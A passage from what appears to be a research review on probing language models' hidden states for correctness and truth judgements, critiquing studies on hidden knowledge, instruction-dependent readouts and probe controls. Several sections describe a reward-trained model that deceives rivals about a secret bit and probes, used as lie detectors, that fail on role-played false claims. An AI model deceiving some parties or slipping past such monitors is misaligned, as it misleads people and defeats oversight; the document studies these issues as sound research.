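Gekhman and colleagues found a larger gap between internal and external measures, and a threshold can't explain it. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different sampled answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and calculated

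K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
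| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would still reject every answer in the table, so a probe can have a misplaced threshold too.

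Like the AUROC, K depends only on the order of the scores. Because K compares answers to the same question, a threshold offset doesn't affect it, even if the offset differs between questions. But a separate shift for each answer could change the ranking. For instance, the probability of generating an answer depends partly on its length and wording, which may be one reason why "Volvo Buses" gets such a low probability. No single threshold could correct this kind of preference among answers.

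Gekhman and colleagues found that K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score, in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example). The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. By the same calculation, the probe's AUROC in the logic test was about 9% higher than the margin's at 0.6 billion parameters and 1% higher at 4 and 8 billion. The two measures are not identical, since K compares answers to the same question, but the contrast is large.

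Gekhman and colleagues in effect tested the margin as a baseline, and the probe still did better, so a missing margin baseline does not explain the gap. Their strongest external score in every setting was the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked to verify it. The model chooses between the letters "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so this probability rises and falls with the margin between the two letters and produces the same ranking. The remaining gap would count as partly concealed under the three regimes.

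The size of the gap is less certain, because the study's external scores may be weaker than necessary. The study used arbitrary letters for verification, a format in which Villuri and colleagues saw some margins reverse. Nothing that drastic happened here, but a prompt with YES and NO might have produced a better ranking. The study defines hidden knowledge relative to every possible external score but tested only three. Its figure of 40% is therefore closer to an upper estimate for this probe than to a fixed property of the models.

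The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, whereas the external scores used no training. The logic study has the same imbalance, but it includes baselines that use only the text. An equivalent check here would train a classifier on only the wording of the same 2,000 questions and their answers.

Gekhman and colleagues did guard against another shortcut. A probe trained on whatever answers a model gives may learn to recognise questions that are easy for the model. They therefore trained mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one to the same question, so that the probe could not use the question's difficulty to tell the two answers apart.

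The tasks also differ. In the logic test, the premises supply all the information required to answer, while a question about a record label depends on a fact from training. The threshold account may hold for judgements about supplied text but fail for recall. A study that applied the same external scores and baselines to both tasks could settle whether it does.

Using the probe to select answers improved accuracy only modestly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest generation probability gave 22.3%. The comparison omits the stronger verification score.

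### Causal questions that contradict common sense

It is less clear which regime applies to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), which reports a gap of about 50 percentage points on causal questions. Ding and Zhang trained a probe on items that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that contradict it, such as a description of a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

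The study does not report an AUROC for the margin, but the proportion of Yes answers offers some indirect evidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70% of the items, so its threshold lay well inside the range of its margins. If those margins had ranked the items perfectly, its balanced accuracy would have been about 79% even with that threshold, but it was 51%. The 32-billion-parameter model answered Yes to only 19% of the items and did no better. A misplaced threshold is therefore an unlikely explanation in these models, and the results resemble concealment.

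Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, answered Yes every time, just as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic test. A model that always answers Yes could have margins that rank the items well or not at all. Ding and Zhang also applied the unembedding matrix to earlier layers and found balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.58. But balanced accuracy also depends on a threshold, so this check can't rule out a good ranking with a misplaced threshold.

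A more basic doubt concerns what the probe detected. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it learned is partly confounded with question format. On the commonsense items, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4, whereas in the logic test the AUROC was no higher than 0.60 up to that layer and rose only in the middle of the network. This early success on the commonsense items suggests that the probe may rely on something simple in the wording. A probe trained on one wording also averaged only 67.2% on other wordings.

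For this reason, Ding and Zhang base their claim about the internal signal on a stricter set of items that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On those items, both the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were always right. The stricter test therefore supports the probe but shows no gap, and the large gap comes from a test with weaker controls.

Changing the answer format does not identify the regime either. Qwen2.5-7B was right 17.5% of the time when it answered Yes or No, and 100% of the time when it chose between two causal directions labelled A and B. But the correct answer was always Yes in the first format and always A in the second. A general tendency to say No would therefore produce the low score, and a tendency to choose A would produce the high one, whatever the model had worked out about each item. An AUROC also can't be calculated from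 the margins, because there are no items whose correct answer is No.

The researchers took 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the vector at the last token with one from a commonsense item that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 for vectors from random items. But they made the replacement at the last layer, where the vector fully determines the next token, so the patched model gives the other item's answer. That answer is right whenever the two items have the same correct answer. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the original vector contained a judgment that the model's answer did not reflect.

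Ding and Zhang say that their public release includes the Yes/No probabilities for every item, so anyone can calculate the missing AUROC. A high value would place the failures in the miscalibrated regime, where a new threshold should correct many of them. A value near 0.5 would mean either a concealed verdict or a probe that detects the format of the question, and only a better-controlled set of items could distinguish them.

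## Can an instruction change the answer without changing the judgement?

Suppose a model answers Yes both when asked whether a proposed answer is correct and when asked whether it is incorrect. It may have judged the proposed answer differently the second time, or it may have made the same judgement but failed to switch from Yes to No. Changing the answer threshold can't fix a failed switch, because the answer margins may then be in the wrong order.

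Jang and colleagues kept the proposed answer fixed and changed only the instruction. They looked in the model's vectors for a judgement that stayed the same when the verdict (the word the model outputs) changed.

### One proposed answer, eleven instructions

In the main experiments, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems, exam questions and trivia questions. The researchers then gave each model the question again, with its own answer and an instruction to say whether that answer was correct. This instruction had eleven versions. Some changed only the symbols, for example asking for A if the answer was correct and B if it wasn't. Others reversed familiar words, so that No meant correct. One version, the negated question, kept the usual meanings of Yes and No but asked whether the answer was incorrect.

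The researchers read the judgement from the last-layer vector just before the verdict. They averaged these vectors over correct answers and subtracted the average over incorrect ones. The resulting direction, w, is the readout. They fitted it under the ordinary Yes/No question and then kept it fixed.

With the ordinary instruction, the readout separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.815, slightly better than the model's own answer margin (0.788). These scores measure agreement with an answer key, so a readable but mistaken judgement lowers them. The same readout did only slightly worse when the symbols changed, scoring 0.798 when A meant correct and 0.792 when B did. But its score fell to 0.650 under the negated question and to 0.640 when No meant correct.

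### Removing what the instruction changed

For each proposed answer, the researchers compared the vectors under two instructions, a and b:

d = h(a) − h(b)

The question and the proposed answer are the same in both runs, so d reflects the change of instruction. For each pair of instructions, they subtracted the average d, then used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to find the few directions along which the remaining differences varied most. These directions form the expression subspace, E. It typically had eight dimensions, out of about 4,000 in the full vectors.

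The average can be safely discarded because a shift shared by every input leaves the AUROC unchanged. A change of instruction can lower the AUROC when it shifts correct and incorrect answers differently.

The last step removes the subspace from the readout:

w_isolated = (I − EEᵀ)w

I is the identity matrix, which leaves w as it is, and EEᵀw is the part of w that lies inside the subspace. The isolated judgement is the score w_isolated gives an input.

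A case with two numbers per vector shows how this works. Let the first number carry the judgement and the second carry the model's leaning towards the word Yes:

| Proposed answer | Vector, "correct?" | Vector, "incorrect?" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (0, 4) |
| Wrong | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (0, −4) |

The differences vary only along the second axis, so E = (0, 1). With w = (1, 1), the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −3 under the ordinary question. Under the negated question, the right answer scores −1 and the wrong one 1, so the readout ranks the wrong answer higher. The part of w inside E is (0, 1), and removing it leaves (1, 0). The right answer then scores 1 and the wrong one −1 under both questions.

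In the real models, E contained about half of w's squared length, the same share as in this example. Removing it did not lower the AUROC under the ordinary question (0.815 before, 0.818 after).

Estimating E requires no answer key, which is why the paper calls the subspace "label-free". Fitting w still does.

### The judgement under new instructions

Jang and colleagues tested the isolated judgement on instructions they had not used to estimate E. They also repeated the experiment on entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and on whether a reply is safe. The last column gives the score of a new readout fitted with labels under the instruction being tested.

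| Task and instruction | Verdict | Original readout | Isolated judgement | Newly fitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, No means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, False means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
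| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The isolated judgement is close to the newly fitted readout in every row. Five other models with up to 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

The method did, however, need examples of negation. For the correctness tests, the researchers estimated E partly from pairs of ordinary and negated questions about entailment and safety. Without those pairs, the isolated judgement scored only 0.733 under the negated correctness question. The subspace therefore transfers from one kind of judgement to another, but estimating it from changes of response format alone recovers only about half of the loss.

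The improvement also looks smaller against other baselines. A more carefully tuned probe, fitted under the ordinary question, scored 0.732 under the negated one, compared with 0.650 for the simple difference of averages. A readout fitted on labelled examples of both letter formats scored 0.794 without removing any subspace. It is reassuring that different methods recover the judgement, but this also means removing the expression subspace isn't the only way to recover it.

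### When the probe fails because the model succeeds

The verdict and the original readout have similar averages under the negated question, but they tend to fail in different places. Two cases show the contrast:

| Case | Verdict, "correct?" | Verdict, "incorrect?" | Readout, "correct?" | Readout, "incorrect?" | Isolated, "incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trivia | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
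| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 0.757 | 0.351 | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.767 |

When the question was negated, the 14-billion-parameter model switched its answer word on about 79% of the trivia questions, and its verdicts stayed as accurate as before. The readout's accuracy fell sharply because the readout had partly learned to track the word the model was about to give, and that word had changed. The smaller model gave the same word to both versions of the question about 71% of the time, so its verdicts became unreliable while the readout still worked.

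The model was answering as well as before, although the fall from 0.859 to 0.174 alone might suggest that it had lost or reversed its judgement. When a probe stops working after a change of instruction, researchers need to refit it or test for this confusion before concluding that the information is gone.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example of the same confusion. A reward-trained model reported a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer always matched, so a probe trained only on those conversations could not distinguish them. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same vectors. The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may only have read a retained copy of it, but the first probe's near-zero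 score clearly didn't mean that the information was missing.

### Is it the model's own judgement?

Agreement with an answer key doesn't show that the isolated judgement is the one the model made. Jang and colleagues therefore fitted another readout to the model's own verdicts under the ordinary question, removed E from it, and applied it to vectors from the negated question. It predicted the ordinary verdicts with a median AUROC of about 0.92. On questions where the ordinary and negated verdicts expressed opposite judgements, the AUROC was 0.953, and they conclude that only the expression of the judgement had changed.

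That subset is less informative than it looks. With Yes/No answers, two verdicts express opposite judgements exactly when the model gives the same word to both questions. A readout that tracked only the word the model was about to give would therefore predict the ordinary verdict perfectly on this subset.

Questions on which the model switches words are a better test, because a readout of the coming word would get them all backwards. Most trivia questions were of this kind for Qwen2.5-14B. On trivia, the readout scored 0.085 before E was removed, close to what a readout of the word would score, and 0.933 afterwards. This is good evidence that the isolated judgement no longer followed the word.

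### What the controls rule out

Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the readout unchanged, but this is a weak control. Eight random directions among 4,000 would contain about 0.2% of w's squared length, while E contains about half, so removing the random directions could hardly have had any effect. A fairer comparison would use subspaces that also contain half of w's squared length but are otherwise random.

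Two other checks are more useful. When the researchers erased the directions that best predicted which instruction the model had received, the readout's median AUROC under the negated question stayed at about 0.69. Removing E raised it to 0.805. (These medians are higher than the averages in the table.) Information about which instruction was present evidently doesn't disrupt the readout. One likely reason is that these directions mostly capture shifts shared by all inputs, which don't affect the ranking.

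The other check addressed the possibility that E contains real changes of judgement. If negation sometimes makes a model assess an answer differently, the paired differences would include that change, and removing the change would make the judgement look more stable than it was. The researchers re-estimated E using only pairs in which the model's two verdicts expressed the same judgement. The isolated judgement still reached a median of 0.784, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on pairs with conflicting verdicts.

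### Where the word takes over

The disruption appears late in the network. When Jang and colleagues fitted the readout halfway through the layers, without any removal, it scored 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one. At nine tenths of the depth, the scores were 0.813 and 0.632. Reading the middle layers would therefore have avoided most of the problem, but would have scored about two points lower than the isolated judgement at the last layer.

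Research on multiple-choice questions suggests a similar order of events. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) kept the answer options in the same order but shuffled their letters, to test whether a probe followed the chosen option's content or its letter. They conclude that two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, choose the content soon after reading the options and attach the letter only as they begin the answer.

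When the middle layers carry a good signal but the model answers wrongly, the late layers may have erased the information, or they may have kept it in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't turn into the right word. Lu and colleagues use their three measurements to tell these apart. If the late layers erased the information, a probe would become less accurate towards the end of the network. If they kept it in the wrong form, the probe would stay accurate but the unembedding matrix, applied to the same vectors, would do worse.

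On the full set of 48 sentences, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model from the grammar study gave the right answer 51.0% of the time, while the unembedding matrix reached 66.7% at its best layer and the probe reached 83.3%. Probe accuracy stayed high through the final layers of the Qwen models, so Lu and colleagues reject erasure as a full explanation.

The 66.7% is hard to interpret because it is the best result from 28 layers on only 48 sentences. If each layer were an independent guess, the best would reach about 64% by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so chance would raise the score less than that, but it could still account for much of the middle step. Since the probe on this model depended on which verbs it was trained on, its high score in the last layers may show only that those layers still contain information about the verb.

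The 14-billion-parameter model is a better test because its probe also worked on new verbs. The model answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, while the probe got all of them right. But when the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, the model scored 91.7% in one format and 93.8% in another, only three or four sentences behind the probe. Most of the original gap seems to have come from how the question presented the options. This fits the distinction between judgement and verdict better than it fits a general failure to use the grammar.

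### Reading the input and producing the answer

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, divided the computation by token position instead of by layer. In five tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they trained separate probes on the tokens of the text being judged and those of the answer. One type of prompt put the instruction before the text, another put it after, and a third gave four worked examples and no instruction.

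Across these prompts, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way on the text's tokens and by up to 2.2 points on the answer's tokens. Probe accuracy on the answer's tokens also rose and fell with the model's own accuracy (rank correlation 0.62), but probe accuracy on the text's tokens did not (−0.15).

In these models, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so an instruction placed after the text can't have influenced the vectors for the text. The probe did about equally well when the instruction came first, so reading it in advance seems to have added little to what the model represented about the text.

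Waldis and colleagues then cut connections inside the models. When they stopped the text's tokens from drawing on the instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points. When they stopped all later tokens, including the answer's, from drawing on it, accuracy fell by 58 points, while the probe on the answer's tokens lost only 3 points.

The drop of 58 points exaggerates the failure to express a judgement. Accuracy fell from about 66% to about 8%, whereas random yes-or-no guesses would be right half the time. Most of the replies were probably no longer valid answers, because the models no longer had the information that they should say "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

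Their test with reversed labels is closer to the work on judgement and verdict. Asking for "no" where the models would normally say "yes" lowered accuracy by up to 20.9 points but hardly changed what probes could read from either set of tokens. Jang and colleagues fitted a separate readout to each instruction and found the same stability, with scores of 0.815 under the ordinary question and 0.805 under the negated one.

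One result complicates the idea that instructions affect only the production of an answer. A readout scored 0.741 at the last token of the proposed answer, before the model had seen any request to judge it, while a readout fitted after the judgement question scored 0.812. Some of the judgement may form only once the model is asked for it. A judgement can therefore be stable across different ways of asking even if it is not complete before the question arrives.

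### Readable or used?

The model may use the isolated judgement under every instruction, or researchers may be able to construct it from the model's vectors even though the model reaches its verdict in another way. The steering test doesn't settle which is true, because it used the original readout.

Jang and colleagues pushed the vectors at three quarters of the depth towards "correct" by one standard deviation along w. This raised the margin for the response meaning "correct" by 2.39 with Yes/No, 1.30 when A meant correct and 0.46 when B did. Pushing along random directions had almost no effect, so w influences the verdict. But the effect was smaller for response formats less like the one used for fitting. Part of the push may therefore have favoured the word Yes itself, as one would expect if half of w lies in the expression subspace.

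A further problem is that the main measurement uses the last-layer vector, which can affect a one-word verdict only through the scores of the possible words. When Qwen2.5-7B ranked the exam answers wrongly under the negated question, those scores did not follow the isolated judgement. If the model used this judgement at all in those runs, it must have done so in an earlier layer.

Steering with a probe that detects the truth better doesn't necessarily change the answer more. In one of Jayabahu's tests, the model had instructions to deceive rivals. When the true bit was 1, steering with the better truth probe varied the share of truthful answers between 36.5% and 52.4%. Steering with the probe that had confused truth with the required answer varied it between 16.1% and 92.9%.

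A more direct test would be to steer the model along the isolated direction in the middle layers, under both the ordinary and the negated question. If steering towards "correct" made Yes more likely under the ordinary question and No more likely under the negated one, that would be strong evidence that the same judgement contributes to both answers. If it made Yes more likely both times, the direction would still include a bias towards the word Yes. If it had an effect only under the ordinary question, that would suggest that the judgement remains readable after negation but no longer helps determine the answer.

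## When does the probe itself mislead?

All of these comparisons assume that a probe measures what its name suggests, but a probe for "truth" or "error" can mislead in two ways. It may score well by detecting a visible feature of the text, such as the length of an answer, which researchers then mistake for hidden knowledge. It may also miss information that the model contains, because researchers read the wrong token or trained the probe on the wrong kind of example.

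### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

Given enough labelled examples, a probe may learn a task on its own instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an older language model. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. They defined

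selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's success is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it could predict the real ones.

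Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe may have relied more on recognising individual words there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Under that assumption, its own method would look unselective because it got 74.48% of the random labels right, although another test had suggested the opposite. A probe must identify a word before it can look up the word's random label, and some vectors make that easier than others.

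Newer studies use controls designed for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's reasoning chain would succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

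A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, because control tasks catch memorisation but not shortcuts that work in both the training and the test data. Suppose that every false statement in a dataset contains the word "not". A probe that detects "not" would be right every time, while a probe trained on random labels would be right on half of any new statements. The selectivity would be 50 points, even though the first probe had only detected a word. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the target property.

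### Questions and layers that the probe has already seen

A probe can also recognise a question from its training data. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a question-answering agent ten times on each of 100 questions. The agent answered 64 questions correctly every time and 23 wrongly every time. A probe trained on nine runs of each question could label the tenth run correctly for those 87 questions just by recognising the question.

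Grouped folds prevent this by putting all the runs of a question in either the training data or the test data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used grouped folds to tune its correctness probes. Grouping still leaves the same kinds of error in both sets, so the arithmetic study also held out one kind of error at a time. This detects a probe that relies on a clue specific to one kind of error, such as the extra zero from multiplying by ten, but not a probe that relies on a clue all the kinds share.

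The choice of layer creates a similar problem. Researchers usually test many layers and report the best one, and if they pick it with the test data, luck inflates its score. Nested selection avoids this by choosing the layer from the training data alone. Villuri and colleagues repeated this selection for each of the 30 logical structures they held out in their YES-or-NO test of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They got layer 18 every time, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.001.

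The risk grows when there are many options and few cases. Mehta and Datta found their main result by scanning 55 combinations of agent step and layer. If no real relationship existed and the combinations were independent, about three would pass a 5% significance test by chance. They therefore lowered the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.05/55, or about 0.0009, and their result passed with a p-value of 0.0003.

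### What the visible text already predicts

To detect a shortcut in the wording, researchers can train a second predictor that sees only the text. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe at the end of a programming prompt to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. The length of the prompt alone predicted this better than chance. The researchers therefore fitted each entry of the vector as a straight-line function of length and subtracted the fit:

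h′ = h − (a + b × length)

This removes only the linear effect of length. If an entry depends on the square of the length, for example, the remainder still contains information about length. A predictor that uses length alone provides a baseline for the probe's score.

Sometimes the text explains nearly all of a probe's accuracy. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers were correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Both differences are smaller than the variation between folds. One baseline used the question's category, a strong clue because the models' accuracy ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% across categories.

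In *Structured but Silent* (2026), however, probes outperformed text-only predictors on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes had to identify which capabilities each request called for. They were right 79.09% of the time, while the text-only predictors, including one based on sentence embeddings, reached about 62%.

Beating a simple text predictor suggests that the model has worked something out from the text. But the vectors depend only on the text and the model's weights, so a more capable reader, such as an attentive person, might learn the same thing from the request itself.

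As a further control, shuffling the premises in the logic test shows how much of a probe's success comes from the plausibility of the conclusion alone, which a simple text-only predictor may be too crude to detect.

### Correct answers behind wrong ones

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case that models encode correctness even when they answer wrongly. The researchers had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, then trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

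The probe's position mattered a lot. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford", and the words after it don't affect whether it is correct. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on sentences that test gender stereotypes, and on maths. The first row uses no probe, only the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

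| Method | Trivia | Stereotypes | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On trivia and maths, a researcher who probed only the end of the reply would have found that the probe did little or no better than the output scores, and might have concluded that the vectors contained no additional information.

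Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. This was more accurate than greedy decoding, choosing at random or choosing the most frequent answer. The gains were minimal on questions that the model usually got right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where it was usually wrong or divided between two answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the right answer and still repeatedly give a wrong one.

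Their grouping of questions exaggerates those gains. When a group contains only questions that the model usually gets wrong, the most frequent answer is nearly always wrong, so another method of choosing can hardly do worse. Also, none of the rival methods used labelled data or ranked whole answers by their probability. When Gekhman and colleagues later compared the probe with ranking by probability, the probe had only a small advantage.

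Another result counts against reading the finding as evidence of firm knowledge behind confident errors. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns of error on trivia questions. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for those that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time. The vectors seem to reveal inconsistent answers much better than repeated mistakes.

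The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most scores were above 0.5. But they reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so 0.45 became 0.55 and no result could fall below chance. After they subtracted the performance achievable from the model's output scores alone, little transfer remained except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. If a probe trained on trivia detects no errors in a maths solution, that is therefore weak evidence that the solution is right or that the model contains no internal sign of a mistake.

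### An audit of generated answers

Villuri and colleagues tested whether visible features could explain this kind of success. They asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument instead of judging a proposed one. They compared probes with a predictor that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. One set of labels came from a keyword rule, and the other from two frontier language models that agreed on 99% to 100% of the answers.

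| How answers were labelled | Ten visible features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient standard | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The last two rows are for a 4-billion-parameter model. Combining the vectors with the ten features did not improve the results. These models often failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, so the failure was usually easy to see in the answer. Before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, also beat every probe on new problems.

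The keyword rule caused a separate problem. It scored an answer by the words it shared with the expected conclusion, and a longer answer, for example, has more chances to share words. A probe that detected length could then predict the label without any information about correctness. Testing the probe on new logical structures would not expose this fault, because the same rule labelled those answers too. With the judges' labels, the share of strictly correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so about two thirds or more of the answers that had counted as correct were not.

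Even if a probe predicts whether a freely written answer is correct, including on new problems, it does not follow that the model has knowledge missing from its answer. The visible answer may predict correctness just as well, and faulty labels may have created part of the signal.

Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't show that the vectors contain nothing beyond the visible text. It doesn't even show that they contain less information than the text. A model's vectors probably reflect the length and completeness of its answer to some extent, so an ideal probe should have come closer to matching the ten features. The actual probe had to learn from vectors with thousands of entries and very few correct answers, so it could easily have missed information that was there.

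The audit also doesn't settle the Hartford case. A wrong city looks as complete as the right one, so length and format should be less useful for detecting wrong trivia answers than for detecting unfinished logical conclusions. The claim that visible features and heuristic labels "reproduce published probing results" is therefore broader than what the audit tested. However, Orgad and colleagues used automatic rules to label the answers for most of their datasets, so the concern about labels applies directly to their work. Relabelling those answers with careful judges and adding a visible-feature baseline would show how much of their result remains.

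When a model can answer only YES or NO, a probe can't rely on the visible quality of the answer, because every YES looks the same. The probe in the logic test still worked under that restriction, so its result is stronger evidence than anything in the generation audit.

### Similar text, similar vectors

In longer tasks, the text that a model reads can explain a pattern in its vectors. Mehta and Datta studied an agent that used Llama-3.1-70B to search for documents over several steps. They compared the vectors from repeated runs of the same question, reasoning that similar vectors at the same step mean the agent has settled on an approach. At the fourth step, greater similarity correlated with less variation in the number of steps the runs took (r = −0.35).

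But runs that retrieve the same documents will tend to have similar vectors and to behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text, measured from its words, predicted the variation better than the vectors did (r = −0.63). A partial correlation estimates what remains once the text is taken into account:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

In this analysis, x is the similarity of the vectors, y is the variation between runs and z is the similarity of the text. The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, was 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero. The published figures are consistent if x and z correlate at about 0.64. The product r(xz) r(yz) would then be about −0.40, which more than accounts for the original correlation of −0.35 between x and y.

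Mehta and Datta would have missed this with a weaker control. When they controlled only for which documents the runs had retrieved, and not for their full text, a correlation of −0.31 remained.

The text may still affect the agent's behaviour through these vectors, so the result doesn't make them irrelevant. But someone predicting how much the runs will vary could use the retrieved text instead. The vectors also didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Their average similarity was 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

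### Directions that change with the conversation

A probe can pass all these controls on short prompts and still mislead in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and calculated

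margin = sum over questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 from the margin, and the probe rates the wrong answer as more factual.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving a few examples reversed the probe's scores. A probe that had partly learned which answer the model was expected to give would behave this way, much like the readout that tracked the upcoming verdict when the question was negated. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data to find a direction that tracked factuality with or without the opposite-day instruction.

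The improved direction also reversed in some conversations. In one, the model played a character who described the spiritual power of chakras and finally claimed to be a god. After this conversation, the probe rated non-factual answers about chakras as more factual than the true ones, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had a much weaker effect.

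The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, so this is not a case of a true internal judgement behind a false answer. Lampinen and colleagues think the vectors adapt to the role the model is playing. Whatever the explanation, a lie detector trained on short prompts could classify the character's false claims as factual. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

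How a model learns something can also matter. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction for "valence", meaning here whether an outcome is good or bad for the agent. In a text-based maze, an unavoidable wind carried the agent to a tile that added 15 points or one that subtracted 15. In some runs, the environment announced the destination three steps in advance. In all runs, it told the model the change in score afterwards.

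They measured how well a direction transferred by comparing how far its AUROCs rose above chance:

retained excess = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

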